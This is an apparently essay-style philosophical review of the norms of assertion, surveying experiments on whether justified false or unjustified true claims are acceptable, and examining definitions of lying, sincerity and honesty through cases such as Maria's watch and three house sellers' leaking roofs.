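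Schechter raises a related problem. Factive theorists usually say their norm evaluates the assertion, but blame attaches to the person who made it. If our intuition that the woman's answer was fine is about the answer itself, her blamelessness doesn't explain it. Schechter admits that a factive theorist can reply that our intuitions are too coarse to separate judgments about the answer from judgments about the woman.

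The cases can rule out norms that nobody would defend, such as the one about volcanoes, and can cast doubt on the truth norm's permission for a lie that happens to be true. But they cannot decide between a factive norm with excuses and a non-factive norm without them, because both views imply that the woman is blameless. Experiments can test whether people tend to deny that someone broke a rule when they mean that she had an excuse. Beyond that, a factive theorist needs an independent reason to think that assertion has a rule about the facts, perhaps one based on the purpose of assertion.

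### Is there a special norm of assertion?

Perhaps the two sides cannot settle which norm governs assertion because assertion has no norm of its own. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, argues that a general norm can take its place, namely that people should not act on epistemically faulty beliefs. When you sincerely tell a tourist that the station is round the corner, you act partly on your belief that it is. If that belief is faulty, the general norm is enough to explain what is wrong with your directions.

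Greenberg illustrates the general norm with Theresa May's decision to call an early British election in 2017. She hoped to increase her majority but lost it. One could say that she should not have called the election, because she lacked sufficient evidence that her majority would grow. This criticises her action as well as her belief.

That distinction separates Greenberg's view from Bernard Williams's. Williams thought that when we object to a sincere assertion as false, we are really objecting to the belief it expresses. Greenberg replies that "You shouldn't have said that" is a criticism of saying it. Schechter, however, thinks that a bad belief need not make an assertion improper. In his example, Robinson believes through wishful thinking that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, and says so when asked about life beyond Earth. Schechter thinks the fault lies in Robinson's belief and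 that, given this belief, Robinson ought to answer as he does.

Greenberg does not say what makes a belief faulty. The fault might be that it is false, unjustified or short of knowledge, so the dispute about assertion becomes a dispute about action. Suppose the woman buys cat food on her way home, acting on the same false belief she expressed to her friend. If false beliefs are faulty, she should not have bought the food or given the answer, though she has an excuse for both. If only unjustified beliefs are faulty, she did nothing wrong in either case. It sounds odd to say she broke a rule by buying cat food, and on Greenberg's view it should sound just as odd to say she broke one by mentioning her cat.

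Greenberg's account treats the would-be liar differently. The liar does not believe that there is a cat in the house, so he is not acting on that belief. He does wrong by trying to deceive his friend. Greenberg thinks it is a mistake to criticise liars for lacking knowledge. If someone hiding Jews under the floorboards tells a Nazi that there are none in the house, it is irrelevant that she doesn't know this to be true.

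According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herman Cappelen argues that what we expect of speakers varies so much with context that there is no single act of assertion for a norm to govern. If he is right, we can still ask whether the woman was careless or deceitful, but not whether she broke the norm of assertion.

Schechter also ends by doubting that assertion has its own norm, and suggests that general principles of helpful communication may be enough. But much the same disagreement about the stolen cat could arise under those principles. As far as the woman could tell, "I have a cat at home" was the most helpful answer to her friend's question, but it gave her friend a false belief.

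## What do ordinary speakers judge?

Both sides say that ordinary speakers agree with them, and for a long time both offered only their own intuitions as evidence. Since 2013, researchers have tested these claims by giving people short stories and asking what the speaker should say, or is permitted to say. The first results favoured factive norms. Most later results favour a justification norm, but small changes to the story or the question can reverse the majority's answer.

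### Maria's watch

In *The test of truth*, Turri (2013) told participants about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory of them. She knows that the inventory is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants then read that the inventory is right, and others that this is one of the rare cases in which it is wrong. Turri asked both groups whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch.

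Turri recruited 66 people in the United States and left out five who failed a comprehension question. Graham reports that when the inventory was wrong, over 80 per cent said that Maria should not claim to have the watch, compared with 3 per cent when it was right. Maria's evidence is the same in both versions, so people who cared only about her evidence should have answered both the same way.

Turri found the same pattern when he varied the story, for example by having a federal prosecutor ask the question instead of a curious neighbour. In another version, participants chose Maria's answer from a range of options. Most had her say that she owned the watch if the inventory was right, but if it was wrong, the most common choice was that she "probably" owned one, which is a true statement about what her evidence supports. So participants recommended a weaker claim when the inventory was wrong,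 even though Maria could not tell the two situations apart.

### "Should", "appropriate" and "permitted"

Turri acknowledged that he could have used words other than "should" and encouraged others to try them. Kneer tried them with the story of June and the station clock. Each of 337 participants read one version and answered one form of the question. When the clock had stopped and the time was really 4.18, 65 per cent said June "should say" it was 5.30, and 85 per cent said it was appropriate or permitted for her to say so. Almost none thought the statement was true.

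Kneer's second story concerned Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob's wife asks what kind of car Jill drives. Bob doesn't know that Jill has replaced the Buick with a Mercedes. Again 65 per cent said Bob should say she drives an American car, while 90 per cent said it would be appropriate for him to say so.

These results raise the possibility that people will accept anything a speaker sincerely believes. To test this, Kneer wrote a story about Carlos, who is waiting at an airport when a woman asks him which gate the flight to Paris leaves from. In one version, Carlos reads "gate 24" on the departures monitor. In the other, he can't find the flight on the monitor but has a hunch that it leaves from gate 24, and comes to believe it. Among the 149 participants, 93 per cent of those who read the first version accepted his answer, compared with 16 per cent of those who read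 the second. Yet 85 per cent of the second group agreed that he believed what he said. The experiment shows that a speaker's reasons affect whether people accept an assertion, but it can't show whether reasons matter more than truth, because the story doesn't reveal which gate the flight left from.

Reuter and Brössel (2018), in *No Knowledge Required*, tested whether people judge an assertion by the speaker's reasons or by its truth. In one story, much like the case of the stolen cat, Maria tells a friend that there is a Rolex in her safe. She saw it there recently, but a burglar has since taken it. Of 44 participants, 40 said that she was permitted to say this. In a companion story, Maria has forgotten that she owns the Rolex and says that there isn't one in her safe, which is true only because a burglar has taken it. Only 11 of 43 participants said that this was permitted, while 21 said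 that it was not and the rest chose "other" or "don't know". In a similar pair of stories about a friend expected at a costume party, 81 per cent of participants approved of the justified falsehood and 17 per cent approved of the unjustified truth.

Turri later objected that the paired stories differ in too many ways. For instance, Maria affirms something in one and denies something in the other, and the answer options came with different reasons attached ("Yes, because she had purchased that watch ..."). These are fair criticisms of the comparison. The attached reasons may have made it easier to approve of Maria's claim about the stolen Rolex, but they seem unlikely to account for nearly all of the 40 answers, since the opposite option had a reason attached too.

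Reuter and Brössel also reran Turri's experiment with some changes, including a malfunctioning electronic database in place of the inventory. 69 per cent of participants said no when asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch, but 77 per cent said yes when asked whether she was permitted to tell him. Reuter and Brössel then removed the statement that Maria knew her database to be fallible, because they suspected that it made her seem less justified. After this change, 63 per cent said yes to the "should" question. One participant explained, "so as far as she knows, she does have that watch."

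### What "should" can mean

We can use "should" to say what a rule requires of someone or what would achieve her aims. Reuter and Brössel illustrate this with a well-known psychological test in which a person puts an object in one of two containers and leaves the room, and someone else moves it to the other. If we ask whether she should look in the first container when she returns, the natural answer is no, because the object isn't there. But she would break no rule by looking there. Similarly, when people say that Maria should not claim to have the Rolex, they may mean only that she wants to tell the truth and would fail.

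In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) tested this explanation by asking participants what they had meant. Graham reports that 180 of 202 people who read Turri's story with the faulty inventory said that Maria should not make the claim. Half of the 180 were then asked to choose one or more of three reasons. Of this half, 91 per cent chose the reason that she would otherwise fail in her intention to tell the truth, and only 10 per cent chose the reason that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half had to choose between the statement that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth and the statement that she would both fail in that intention and violate a rule, and 35 per cent chose the second.

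That is a substantial minority, and people who explain an answer afterwards may give whatever reason sounds sensible instead of the one they had in mind. Marsili and Wiegmann's second test does not depend on such explanations. They changed the story so that Maria had already told her guest that she had the watch, and asked whether she *should have* told him. Since it is too late to advise her, participants have more reason to hear this as a question about whether she behaved properly. Some participants were given the statement that she should have made the claim, and 82 per cent agreed. Others were given the statement that she should not have made it, and 73 per cent disagreed. In all, 155 of 200 gave the non-factive answer. In three further stories, about mislabelled coffee, a stolen car and a concert with a last-minute change of band, around 90 per cent denied that the speaker should not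 have made the false claim.

Turri had anticipated part of this objection. In *The distinctive “should” of assertability* (2017), participants judged whether a speaker should assert something and rated how moral, rational, polite, legal and foolish the assertion would be. The assertion's truth predicted their "should" judgments better than any of these ratings did. Participants therefore probably did not take "should" to be merely about manners or morals. But a false assertion can defeat a speaker's aim of telling the truth without being rude, immoral or irrational, so the ratings do not rule out Marsili and Wiegmann's explanation.

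### Three countries and a replication

Nearly all of these participants were American. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer 2021) tested 1,091 people in those countries, each in their own language. When Bob had good reason to believe that Jill drove an American car, but she had switched to a German one, 80 per cent of Americans, 75 per cent of Germans and 83 per cent of Japanese participants said that he should say she drove an American car. In the airport story, at least 96 per cent in each country accepted Carlos's answer when he had read it on the monitor. When he had only a hunch, 12 per cent of Americans, 7 per cent of Germans and 2 per cent of Japanese participants accepted it.

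In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri (2021) repeated his original experiment with 210 people, using the exact wording of 2013. Half of them read the story without the sentence about the inventory's fallibility, but this made no difference. When the inventory was wrong, 18.8 per cent said that Maria should claim to have the watch, compared with 92.7 per cent when it was right.

The following table gives the share of participants who accepted the false but justified claim in the main experiments.

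| Experiment | Story | Has the speaker already made the claim? | Question | Accepted the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turri (2013) | watch inventory | no | should she say it? | under 20% |
| Turri (2021) | watch inventory | no | should she say it? | 19% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann | watch inventory | no | should she say it? | 11% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann | watch inventory | yes | should she have said it? | 78% |
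| Reuter and Brössel | watch database, known to be fallible | yes | should she say it? | 19% |
| Reuter and Brössel | watch database, known to be fallible | yes | was she permitted to say it? | 77% |
| Reuter and Brössel | watch database, fallibility not mentioned | yes | should she say it? | 63% |
| Kneer (2018) | American car | no | should he say it? | 65% |
| Kneer (2018) | American car | no | is it appropriate to say it? | 90% |
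| Kneer (2021) | American car | no | should he say it? | 75–83% |

### Why do the answers flip?

Asking whether an assertion is permissible, rather than whether the speaker should make it, clearly raises approval. This is partly because "should" sets a higher standard. As Kneer points out, it may be permissible to wear jeans to a wedding even though it isn't true that one should. But this difference can't fully explain Turri's result, because nearly everyone said that Maria *should* claim to have the watch when the inventory was right.

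The choice between "should" and "permitted" also cannot explain why the experiments differ. Kneer's 2021 car story used "should", and at least three-quarters of participants in each country still accepted the false claim. In his airport experiment of the same year, it made no difference whether he asked if Carlos "should have said" what he did or if saying it "was appropriate".

Marsili and Wiegmann's two versions of the watch story suggest that the tense of the question matters, not just whether the speaker has already made the claim. In Reuter and Brössel's story, Maria had already answered her guest, but Reuter and Brössel still asked whether she *should tell* him, and most people said no if they had read that she knew the database was fallible. But tense doesn't explain Kneer's results with the car, because Bob had not yet spoken and the question was in the present tense.

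Reuter and Brössel attribute the rise from 19 to 63 per cent to removing the sentence about fallibility. But Turri removed the same sentence without effect, and Marsili and Wiegmann had also removed it when 89 per cent of their participants said no. The more likely cause is another change Reuter and Brössel made at the same time. Their first version says that this was "one of those rare cases" in which the database malfunctioned, while their second says that it malfunctioned "unbeknownst to Maria". This wording encourages readers to see the situation as Maria does. Kneer's clock story also uses "unbeknownst", and Jill changes her car without Bob's knowledge. Turri's original story does not explicitly say that Maria is unaware of the mistake.

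This suggests that much of the disagreement between experiments comes from whose perspective participants take. Maria's inventory lists the watch, so participants who answer from her perspective would think she should say that she has it. But participants know that the inventory is wrong, so if they answer from their own perspective, they would think she shouldn't. Turri treats perspective-taking as a source of distortion and prefers questions that discourage it. But a supporter of the justification norm could equally regard answers from the participant's perspective as distorted, because they rely on information that Maria doesn't have. Deciding which perspective participants ought to take therefore settles much of the dispute in advance.

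### Does "justified" depend on truth?

In a second experiment in the 2021 paper, Turri challenged the assumption that people judge a speaker's justification without regard to whether she is right. He told 399 people about Maria and her inventory and asked whether her evidence "does justify" or "does not justify" her. When the inventory was right, virtually everyone said it justified her both in thinking and in saying that she had the watch. When it was wrong, 71 per cent said it justified her in thinking so, but only 40 per cent said it justified her in saying so. Other participants chose between "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", and the figures for the wrong inventory fell to 20 per cent for thinking and 10 per cent for saying.

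If ordinary people think that evidence for a falsehood never really justifies asserting it, their justification norm is factive, as it would be on Littlejohn's and Williamson's views. But the second set of options encourages that answer. Someone who has just read that the inventory was wrong may say the evidence "only seems to justify" Maria's claim simply because it was misleading, without meaning that she was wrong to rely on it.

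The gap between 71 and 40 per cent is harder to explain away, because the options there were neutral and only one word of the sentence changed. At least some people seem to hold speech to a higher standard than belief. Still, when Kneer asked people in three countries whether Bob's false belief about Jill's car was justified, the vast majority said it was, so people don't generally refuse to call a false belief justified.

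### Drivers, bakers and excuses

Defenders of factive norms can say that participants who call a false assertion permissible are excusing the speaker, and there is evidence that people confuse being excused with following the rules. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw ran seven experiments in which someone blamelessly breaks a rule, and found that roughly half of participants denied that any rule had been broken.

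In one of their stories, which Graham describes, Doreen is driving home after having her car serviced. Her speedometer shows 55 miles per hour, the legal limit, but because of a mistake by the mechanic she is really doing 65. Almost everyone said that nobody should criticise her. Although she was speeding, only about half agreed that she was doing something incorrect in any sense. When participants could say that she had broken a rule *inadvertently*, well over 90 per cent did. Apparently they had realised all along that she was breaking the limit but had not wanted to say so in a way that implied blame.

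Turri found the same reluctance with assertions. In his example, Robert buys what he takes to be an 1804 silver dollar from a dealer who has altered the date on a 1904 coin, and tells his dinner guests that he owns an 1804 dollar. About half of participants said no when asked whether Robert made a false statement, but everyone said yes when asked whether he *unintentionally* made one. Turri concludes that critics of factive norms show the same reluctance when they say that reasonable false assertions are fine.

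The coin study shows that wanting to excuse someone can distort even a plain description of the facts, but it doesn't show that Robert broke a rule. In Doreen's case, we know there is a speed limit before we ask anyone about her. In Robert's case, we know independently only that his statement was false, and the question at issue is whether a rule forbids false assertions.

Marsili and Wiegmann therefore applied Turri and Blouw's own test to the watch story. They asked the 155 people who had given non-factive answers whether Maria had inadvertently violated the rules of conversation, or had not violated them, because she had the best reasons to believe what she said. If these people had merely been excusing her, most should have chosen the first option, as most did for Doreen, but 139 chose the second.

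The two explanations were not evenly matched, since only the second gave Maria credit for her reasons. A later version was fairer and avoided the phrase "rules of conversation", which some participants might have found obscure. First, 76 per cent said that it was permissible for Maria to say that she had the watch, and 24 per cent said that she should not have said it. Those who said it was permissible then chose between two accounts of her responsibility. Of this group, 74 per cent said that it was her responsibility to answer on the evidence available to her, so she did the right thing. The other 26 per cent said that it was her responsibility to say the truth, but she was excusable for getting it wrong. So about 56 per cent of all participants thought that Maria had done the right thing, and about 20 per cent excused her. That is still a majority against the factive view, but a much smaller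 one than 139 out of 155.

Kneer and Marsili give two more arguments against the appeal to excuses. In Turri and Blouw's experiments, about half of participants consistently denied that a rule had been broken, whereas three-quarters or more usually call a justified false assertion permissible. Participants in several experiments also said that the speaker *should* make the assertion, and we don't normally recommend that people do things they will need an excuse for. This second argument is weaker than it looks, since participants might recommend an action based on the speaker's evidence even if it would break a rule, just as we would tell Doreen to keep to 55 on her speedometer.

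Kneer and Marsili also complain that defenders of factive norms change their predictions to suit the data, first expecting people to condemn false assertions and then to excuse them. That is unfair to Turri, who reported in the same 2013 paper both that people condemn Maria's claim and that they tend to excuse rule-breakers. But his theory still needs a way to predict, before the experiment, whether people will condemn a false assertion or excuse it.

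### Can people "know" what is false?

So far these experiments have mostly concerned truth. In Gettier cases, the public seems to disagree with the knowledge norm even more strongly. In one case, June's clock had stopped but happened to show the right time. About a third of Kneer's participants said she knew the time, while at least 93 per cent said she should, or could appropriately, tell her friend. When Jill had replaced her Buick with another American car, 32 per cent said Bob knew she drove an American car, and 97 per cent said it would be appropriate for him to say so.

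Turri had reached the opposite conclusion. An overwhelming majority of his participants said that Sarah, in the fake-barn case, knows she is looking at a barn and should say so. Views were more divided about Angelo, who hears two bangs in a forest and concludes that someone is hunting deer nearby. The bangs came from a vehicle backfiring, but a silent hunter with a bow happens to be there too. In such cases, a strong majority still judged either that the person knew and should speak or that he didn't know and shouldn't.

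Kneer suspects that the format of the question produced this agreement. Participants had to choose a single statement covering both knowledge and assertion, such as that the person did not know something and yet should assert it, which sounds like advice to speak without good grounds. When Kneer asked participants about knowledge and assertion separately, their answers to the two questions diverged. His format seems the better test, because people could give both answers without endorsing an odd-sounding combination.

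Another complication is that many people do not use "know" as philosophers do. In Kneer's clock experiment, between 21 and 24 per cent said that June knew it was 5.30 when it was really 4.18, although almost none of them thought it was 5.30. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues found a much stronger tendency to call false beliefs knowledge among 1,295 Americans, a sample that matched the population in age, gender and party. Each participant read 16 short descriptions of a man called Steve and judged whether he knew either that an invented astrophysical phenomenon exists or that nitrous oxide emissions accelerate climate change. The descriptions varied in whether the claim was true, how good Steve's grounds were, and whether he was confident or uncertain.

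Steve's confidence had the largest effect on whether participants credited him with knowledge. Making him uncertain lowered the chance that they did so by 42 percentage points, while making his claim false lowered it by 18. The quality of his grounds had little effect. Participants credited him with knowledge about half the time when he was confident of something false, but less than a third of the time when he was uncertain of something true that had strong scientific support.

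If one can "know" a falsehood in the ordinary sense, the knowledge norm, on which one should assert only what one knows, need not forbid the woman's answer about her cat. But the norm would then no longer require assertions to be true, a requirement that Williamson and Turri defend. Even this loose sense of "know" doesn't fit the judgments about assertion. Only about a quarter of Kneer's participants said that June knew the wrong time, but 85 per cent accepted her saying it. Steve's case also suggests that people often count confidence without good grounds as knowledge, yet hardly anyone thought that Carlos's hunch entitled him to name a gate.

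The answers about Steve may not mean what they seem to mean. "Know" can describe how things seemed to someone, as with the people who "knew" that Clinton would win, and participants who read that Steve is confident may be reporting his point of view. In the climate stories, some participants may also have ignored the instruction to suppose that nitrous oxide does not accelerate climate change. This can't be the main explanation, though, because the results for the invented astrophysical phenomenon were nearly the same.

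### What can a survey tell us about a norm?

How much these surveys matter depends on the kind of norm in question. Graham is interested in the social norm of assertion, the rule that people expect one another to follow and enforce, however mildly, with praise and blame. If most members of a community would not hold a false but well-supported claim against the speaker, that is direct evidence about their social norm, but less direct evidence about a rule that supposedly makes assertion what it is. Graham's example is professional basketball, whose rules restrict physical contact but whose referees let much of it pass. A survey of what players and spectators accept would reveal the lenient rule in force, not the one in the rule-book. Assertion has no rule-book, so someone who believes in a stricter rule needs other evidence that it exists.

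Turri himself warns against treating support for one norm as evidence against another. People may expect assertions to be both well supported and true, and tolerate exceptions to each, as they do with most social rules. The experiments fit this suggestion fairly well. In Kneer's three-country study, for instance, false claims received somewhat less approval than true ones, even though most people accepted both. But Marsili's view that truth is the aim of assertion predicts the same small difference, and these surveys do not show whether people treat truth as an aim they care about or a rule they enforce leniently.

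Studying what people do, as well as what they say, would help. Kneer and Marsili describe a 2023 study by Pozzi and Mazzarella of how confident speakers lose credibility. Speakers who were wrong but had good reasons did not damage their reputations, while those who were right without good reasons lost some credibility. People enforce norms partly by withdrawing trust, so this is better evidence for a justification norm than another survey on whether Maria may mention her watch. Turri supports a factive norm by citing research that young children correct false statements and prefer to learn from reliable speakers. Kneer and Marsili reply that this research does not separate speakers who say false things from those who lack good reasons. Three-year-olds also have trouble understanding that someone can hold a false belief, so we would not expect them to make allowances for it.

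In most of these studies, paid online volunteers read about strangers and trivial matters. Kneer cautions that people in small-scale societies, whose norms can be very different, might answer differently. Reuter and Brössel also distinguish the norm a society has from the norm it ought to have. If Steve's case is typical, many people already treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. A survey could show that they had also begun to accept confident guesses as assertions, but not that the change was an improvement.

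## Is a warranted falsehood dishonest?

A philosopher can hold that the woman with the stolen cat broke a rule of assertion without thinking she lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a person lies if four conditions hold.

1. She makes a statement.
2. She believes that the statement is false.
3. She addresses it to another person.
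4. She intends that person to believe that it is true.

The woman made a statement to her friend and wanted her friend to believe it. But she believed it herself, so the second condition fails and she did not lie. The would-be liar whose house contained a stray meets all four conditions, because the definition depends on what he believed about the cat, not where the cat was. If the definition is right, he lied even though what he said was true.

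The encyclopedia takes a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo Ibbieta is a prisoner of the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War, and his guards want to know where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. By chance Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied to the guards, although he did not deceive them about where Gris was.

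The woman did not lie under other definitions either. The Oxford English Dictionary defines lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive. Her statement was false, and she wanted her friend to believe it, but she did not intend to deceive, since she thought it was true. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers have argued that a person can lie without intending to deceive. Dropping this fourth condition makes more statements count as lies, but not hers, because she believed what she said.

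However, a person can be dishonest without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before. She has not lied under the traditional definition, but she has tried to deceive John. So the woman with the cat might still have been dishonest in a way that the definition of lying doesn't cover.

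### Can a true statement be a lie?

Some philosophers and psychologists reject the traditional verdict on Ibbieta because they think a lie has to be false. Turri and Turri tested this view in *The Truth about Lying* (2015) with a story about Jacob, whose friend Mary has exposed government corruption. Federal agents ask him where she is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is at the grocery store. In one version, he tries to mislead the agents by saying she is at the store, which is true. In the other, he tells them what he believes, which is false.

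They first asked 170 people in the United States either whether Jacob lied or whether he told the truth. When he had tried to mislead the agents, 78 per cent said that he lied or that he did not tell the truth. When he had been honest but wrong, only 8 per cent did.

These figures support the traditional definition, but Turri and Turri doubted that participants meant what they appeared to mean. Participants might have been describing the situation as Jacob saw it, or saying that he lied because they had no other way to express disapproval. Turri and Turri therefore ran a second experiment, in which 167 people chose from four descriptions that separated trying to lie from succeeding. When Jacob's statement was meant to mislead but was true, 88 per cent now said that he "tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and only 2 of 41 said that he succeeded. In a third experiment, with 80 people,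 10 per cent of those who read the version with the true statement said that he actually lied, while the rest said he only thought he had. Turri and Turri concluded that lying requires falsity.

Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann replied in 2016 that these options make little sense to anyone who holds the traditional view that lying is saying what one believes to be false, because a person can hardly try to do that and fail. Participants who held this view might have taken the question to be whether Jacob had managed to say something false. The three psychologists repeated both experiments with longer options, such as "actually did lie although what he said turned out to be true" and "only thinks he lied because what he said turned out to be true". This time 72 per cent in one experiment and 81 per cent in the other said that he lied.

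They also used the original format with a story in which Jacob makes a promise, does his best to keep it and fails. Most participants said that he "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", which is plainly wrong, because he did make the promise. Apparently the format leads people to report that something went wrong, even if the question is about something else.

Later experiments support this diagnosis. They used a story about Karen, who tells her neighbour that her children did not swim in his pool while he was away. She thinks that they did, but they didn't. 266 people chose the answer that Karen "thinks she lied but did not actually lie". When asked what this answer implied about whether she lied, 58 per cent of them said it implied that she did. In another experiment, 300 people were asked whether Karen lied, and half of them were told to answer from their own perspective,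 using all the facts in the story. About 73 per cent of each half said yes, so people probably don't call her a liar only because they are taking her perspective.

Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, discusses another argument by Turri, which concludes that lies must be false. Suppose a politician lies to his audience that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, and they believe him. It seems to follow that their belief is false, but this would not follow if lies could be true. Dougherty answers that "lie" can refer either to what someone does or to what he says. We may call only a false claim "a lie" in the second sense and still hold that a person who says something true can be lying.

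On balance, the evidence favours the traditional view of Ibbieta and the would-be liar. But the woman's case does not depend on that view, because even those who think a lie must be false think it must also be insincere. When Jacob was honest but wrong, 88 per cent of participants in the second experiment said he tried to tell the truth and failed, and hardly anyone thought he had lied.

### Sincerity and Accuracy

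Bernard Williams (2002), in *Truth and truthfulness*, explains why people value honest speakers by imagining a small society with a common language but no writing. Its members are in different places at different times, so each can observe things that the others can't, and they all gain by pooling what they learn. But someone may pass on a mistaken belief, or hide a correct one, like a hunter who has found prey and would rather keep it for his own family. The group therefore needs its members both to take care in forming beliefs and to say what they believe. Williams calls these dispositions Accuracy and Sincerity, and treats both as virtues.

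He capitalizes these words because they are technical terms. "Accuracy" can mislead, since an accurate report in ordinary English is a correct one, while Accuracy in his sense is a trait of people. A review in The New York Review of Books describes it as taking care, within reasonable limits, to have the best evidence and to weigh it impartially. A person can have this trait and still be wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Truthfulness* gives the example of a member of the society who shouts that a bear is coming when it is really an enemy in a convincing bear suit. The warning is false, though it is sincere and as careful as anyone could expect. The woman's answer about her cat was likewise inaccurate, but she did not lack Accuracy.

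Christian Miller initially defines an honest person as one who is reliably disposed "to not distort the facts as the agent sees them" (quoted in Byerly, *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency*). His definition does not mention care. People distort the facts, in this sense, when they represent things to others as being a way they do not take them to be.

Miller applies his view to extreme examples in Cardiff University's *Honesty and Radically Opposing Views* (2021). Samantha, a member of the Flat Earth Society, sincerely believes that the Earth is flat. When a friend asks about its shape, she says that it is flat, and Miller thinks this is perfectly honest. On another occasion she wants to keep her opinions secret, so she tells the friend that the Earth is round. What she says is true, but she says it dishonestly. Miller allows that Samantha may lack curiosity, open-mindedness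 and wisdom, but he denies that her mistake makes her dishonest.

If Samantha is honest, the woman with the cat certainly is too, since she had much better reasons. But Miller's view looks too generous to people who are to blame for their false beliefs, and Williams's two virtues provide a way to test it.

### Three leaking roofs

Three people are selling their houses, and a buyer asks each of them about the roof. Each says, "The roof is sound," and believes it, but all three are wrong.

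Ruth had a surveyor inspect her roof last month, and he missed a crack under the tiles. Colin has never looked at his roof or paid anyone else to, and assumes it is fine. Moira noticed a damp patch on her bedroom ceiling in the spring. She stayed out of the attic because she was about to sell the house and did not want to find a leak. She told herself the patch was condensation and eventually believed it.

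Like the woman with the stolen cat, Ruth was sincere and took reasonable care, and an honest person could hardly have done more.

Colin was sincere about the roof but did not take care, so he lacks Accuracy. By Miller's definition he was honest, because he described the roof as he took it to be. That seems right as far as the roof is concerned. But a buyer will naturally assume that a seller who flatly says the roof is sound has some basis for saying so, and the facts as Colin sees them include that he never checked. If he realises what the buyer is assuming and willingly leaves it uncorrected, he misleads the buyer about himself, much as John's girlfriend misled John. He could have avoided this by adding that he had never had the roof inspected. If it never occurs to him that the buyer is assuming this, he is careless but not dishonest.

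Moira is harder to judge. Some readers of Miller's article objected to his verdicts. One wrote that it is not honest to hold a belief by wilfully ignoring the evidence against it, and another called this lying to oneself. Miller recognises intellectual honesty as a separate virtue, but his *Intellectual Honesty (2022)* again centres it on not intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them. Someone can avoid evidence without distorting any fact she is aware of. Moira made sure she would not learn whether there was a leak, so she had no known leak to misrepresent.

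Williams better explains what went wrong in the spring. He includes in Accuracy the ability to resist wishful thinking, and remarks how short the steps are from enjoying the thought of something, to enjoying the thought that it is true, to believing it. Moira believed the roof was sound because she wanted it to be, when she should have looked in the attic.

He also observes that people can sometimes deliberately acquire a belief by a method that has nothing to do with its truth, but to keep the belief they must forget how they got it or find some story that connects the method with the truth. If Moira remembers why she stayed out of the attic, she probably still has doubts about the roof. In that case her flat answer conceals both her doubts and the damp patch, which any buyer would want to hear about. Miller's own definition then makes her dishonest, without any special rule against self-deception.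 If she has really forgotten both the patch and her reasons for ignoring it, she is honest with the buyer, and her fault lies in what she did months earlier.

Honesty requires a speaker to believe what she says and to be sincere in what she conveys about her reasons for saying it. Given this second requirement, honesty does not seem to require care as well. Carelessness and avoidance are separate faults that become dishonesty when the speaker hides them.

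### Sounding surer than one is

The same reasoning applies to a speaker who exaggerates how much she knows. Suppose you tell your friend flatly that his lottery ticket has lost, although your only evidence is the odds. You believe it, and it is true, so you haven't lied on the traditional definition. But if asserting something represents you as knowing it, as Benton holds, you have conveyed that you know the result while aware that you don't.

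In the interview *Can We Be Honest* (Miller's Book Review), Miller gives the example of claiming to be a chess grandmaster when he knows he isn't one. What a person knows about a lottery is a fact about her, just as her chess rank is. If she deliberately gives a false impression of what she knows, she distorts the facts as she sees them, even if she is right about the ticket. Byerly notes that on Miller's account she need not plan this consciously, so a person who habitually sounds certain to impress people may be dishonest without having thought about it.

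A flat assertion may not always give this impression. Williams rejects Williamson's comparison of assertions with orders, which require authority. He argues that ordering is a special form of telling someone to do something, since one driver can tell another to get out of the way without having any authority over him. The factual equivalent of telling someone to do something is telling someone that something is so, which is already assertion. A hearer who doubts what he is told doubts either that the speaker believes it or that the belief is true, and neither doubt is about whether the speaker has authority.

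This is a good objection to the comparison with orders, but speakers can still mislead people about their reasons. If your friend throws the ticket away because he thinks you have seen the result, it doesn't matter to him whether philosophers call what you conveyed "authority". Whether you misled him depends on what he would naturally take you to know, which varies from case to case. The quiz contestant misled nobody about what she knew, since the host had insisted on a guess, and Captain Aubrey was not pretending to have inside information. Even if flat assertions normally suggest knowledge, a speaker who lacks it is dishonest only if she is aware that she lacks it and intends, or is content, for her hearers to think she has it.

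Some philosophers go further and define lying in terms of knowledge. Benton proposed in 2018 that to lie is, roughly, to assert something you know you do not know. Under this definition, your remark about the lottery ticket is a lie, not merely a misleading truth. Ben Holguín argued in 2021 that a person lies in asserting something if and only if she knows that it is false. Since Ibbieta's claim was true, he could not have known that it was false, so Holguín's view implies that he did not lie.

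Benton's definition seems to count too much as lying. Aubrey knew that he did not know when the French would attack, but he was not lying to his crew. Benton can reply that predictions have their own standard. Stella, the teacher who does not believe in evolution, is a harder case. She seems to realise that she does not know what she tells her class, so she is lying by Benton's definition, although she is trying to give her pupils the best-supported account. The traditional definition has the same problem, because as a creationist she believes that what she says is false, and she presumably wants the children to believe it.

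Holguín's definition seems too narrow, and not only because of Ibbieta. A man might read 4.35 from the stopped clock in the café when it happens to be 4.35. If he wants a stranger to miss the five o'clock train and tells her that it is 4.05, he says something false, which he believes to be false, in order to deceive her. Yet on the usual view of such cases he does not know that it is 4.35, so he does not know that "4.05" is wrong, and on Holguín's definition he has not lied. Turri and Turri said that Jacob only tried to lie, but that is harder to say of this man, because Jacob's statement was true. Marsili summed up the traditional view as "If you think you lied, you lied", and it is difficult to see why a faulty clock should make this man an exception.

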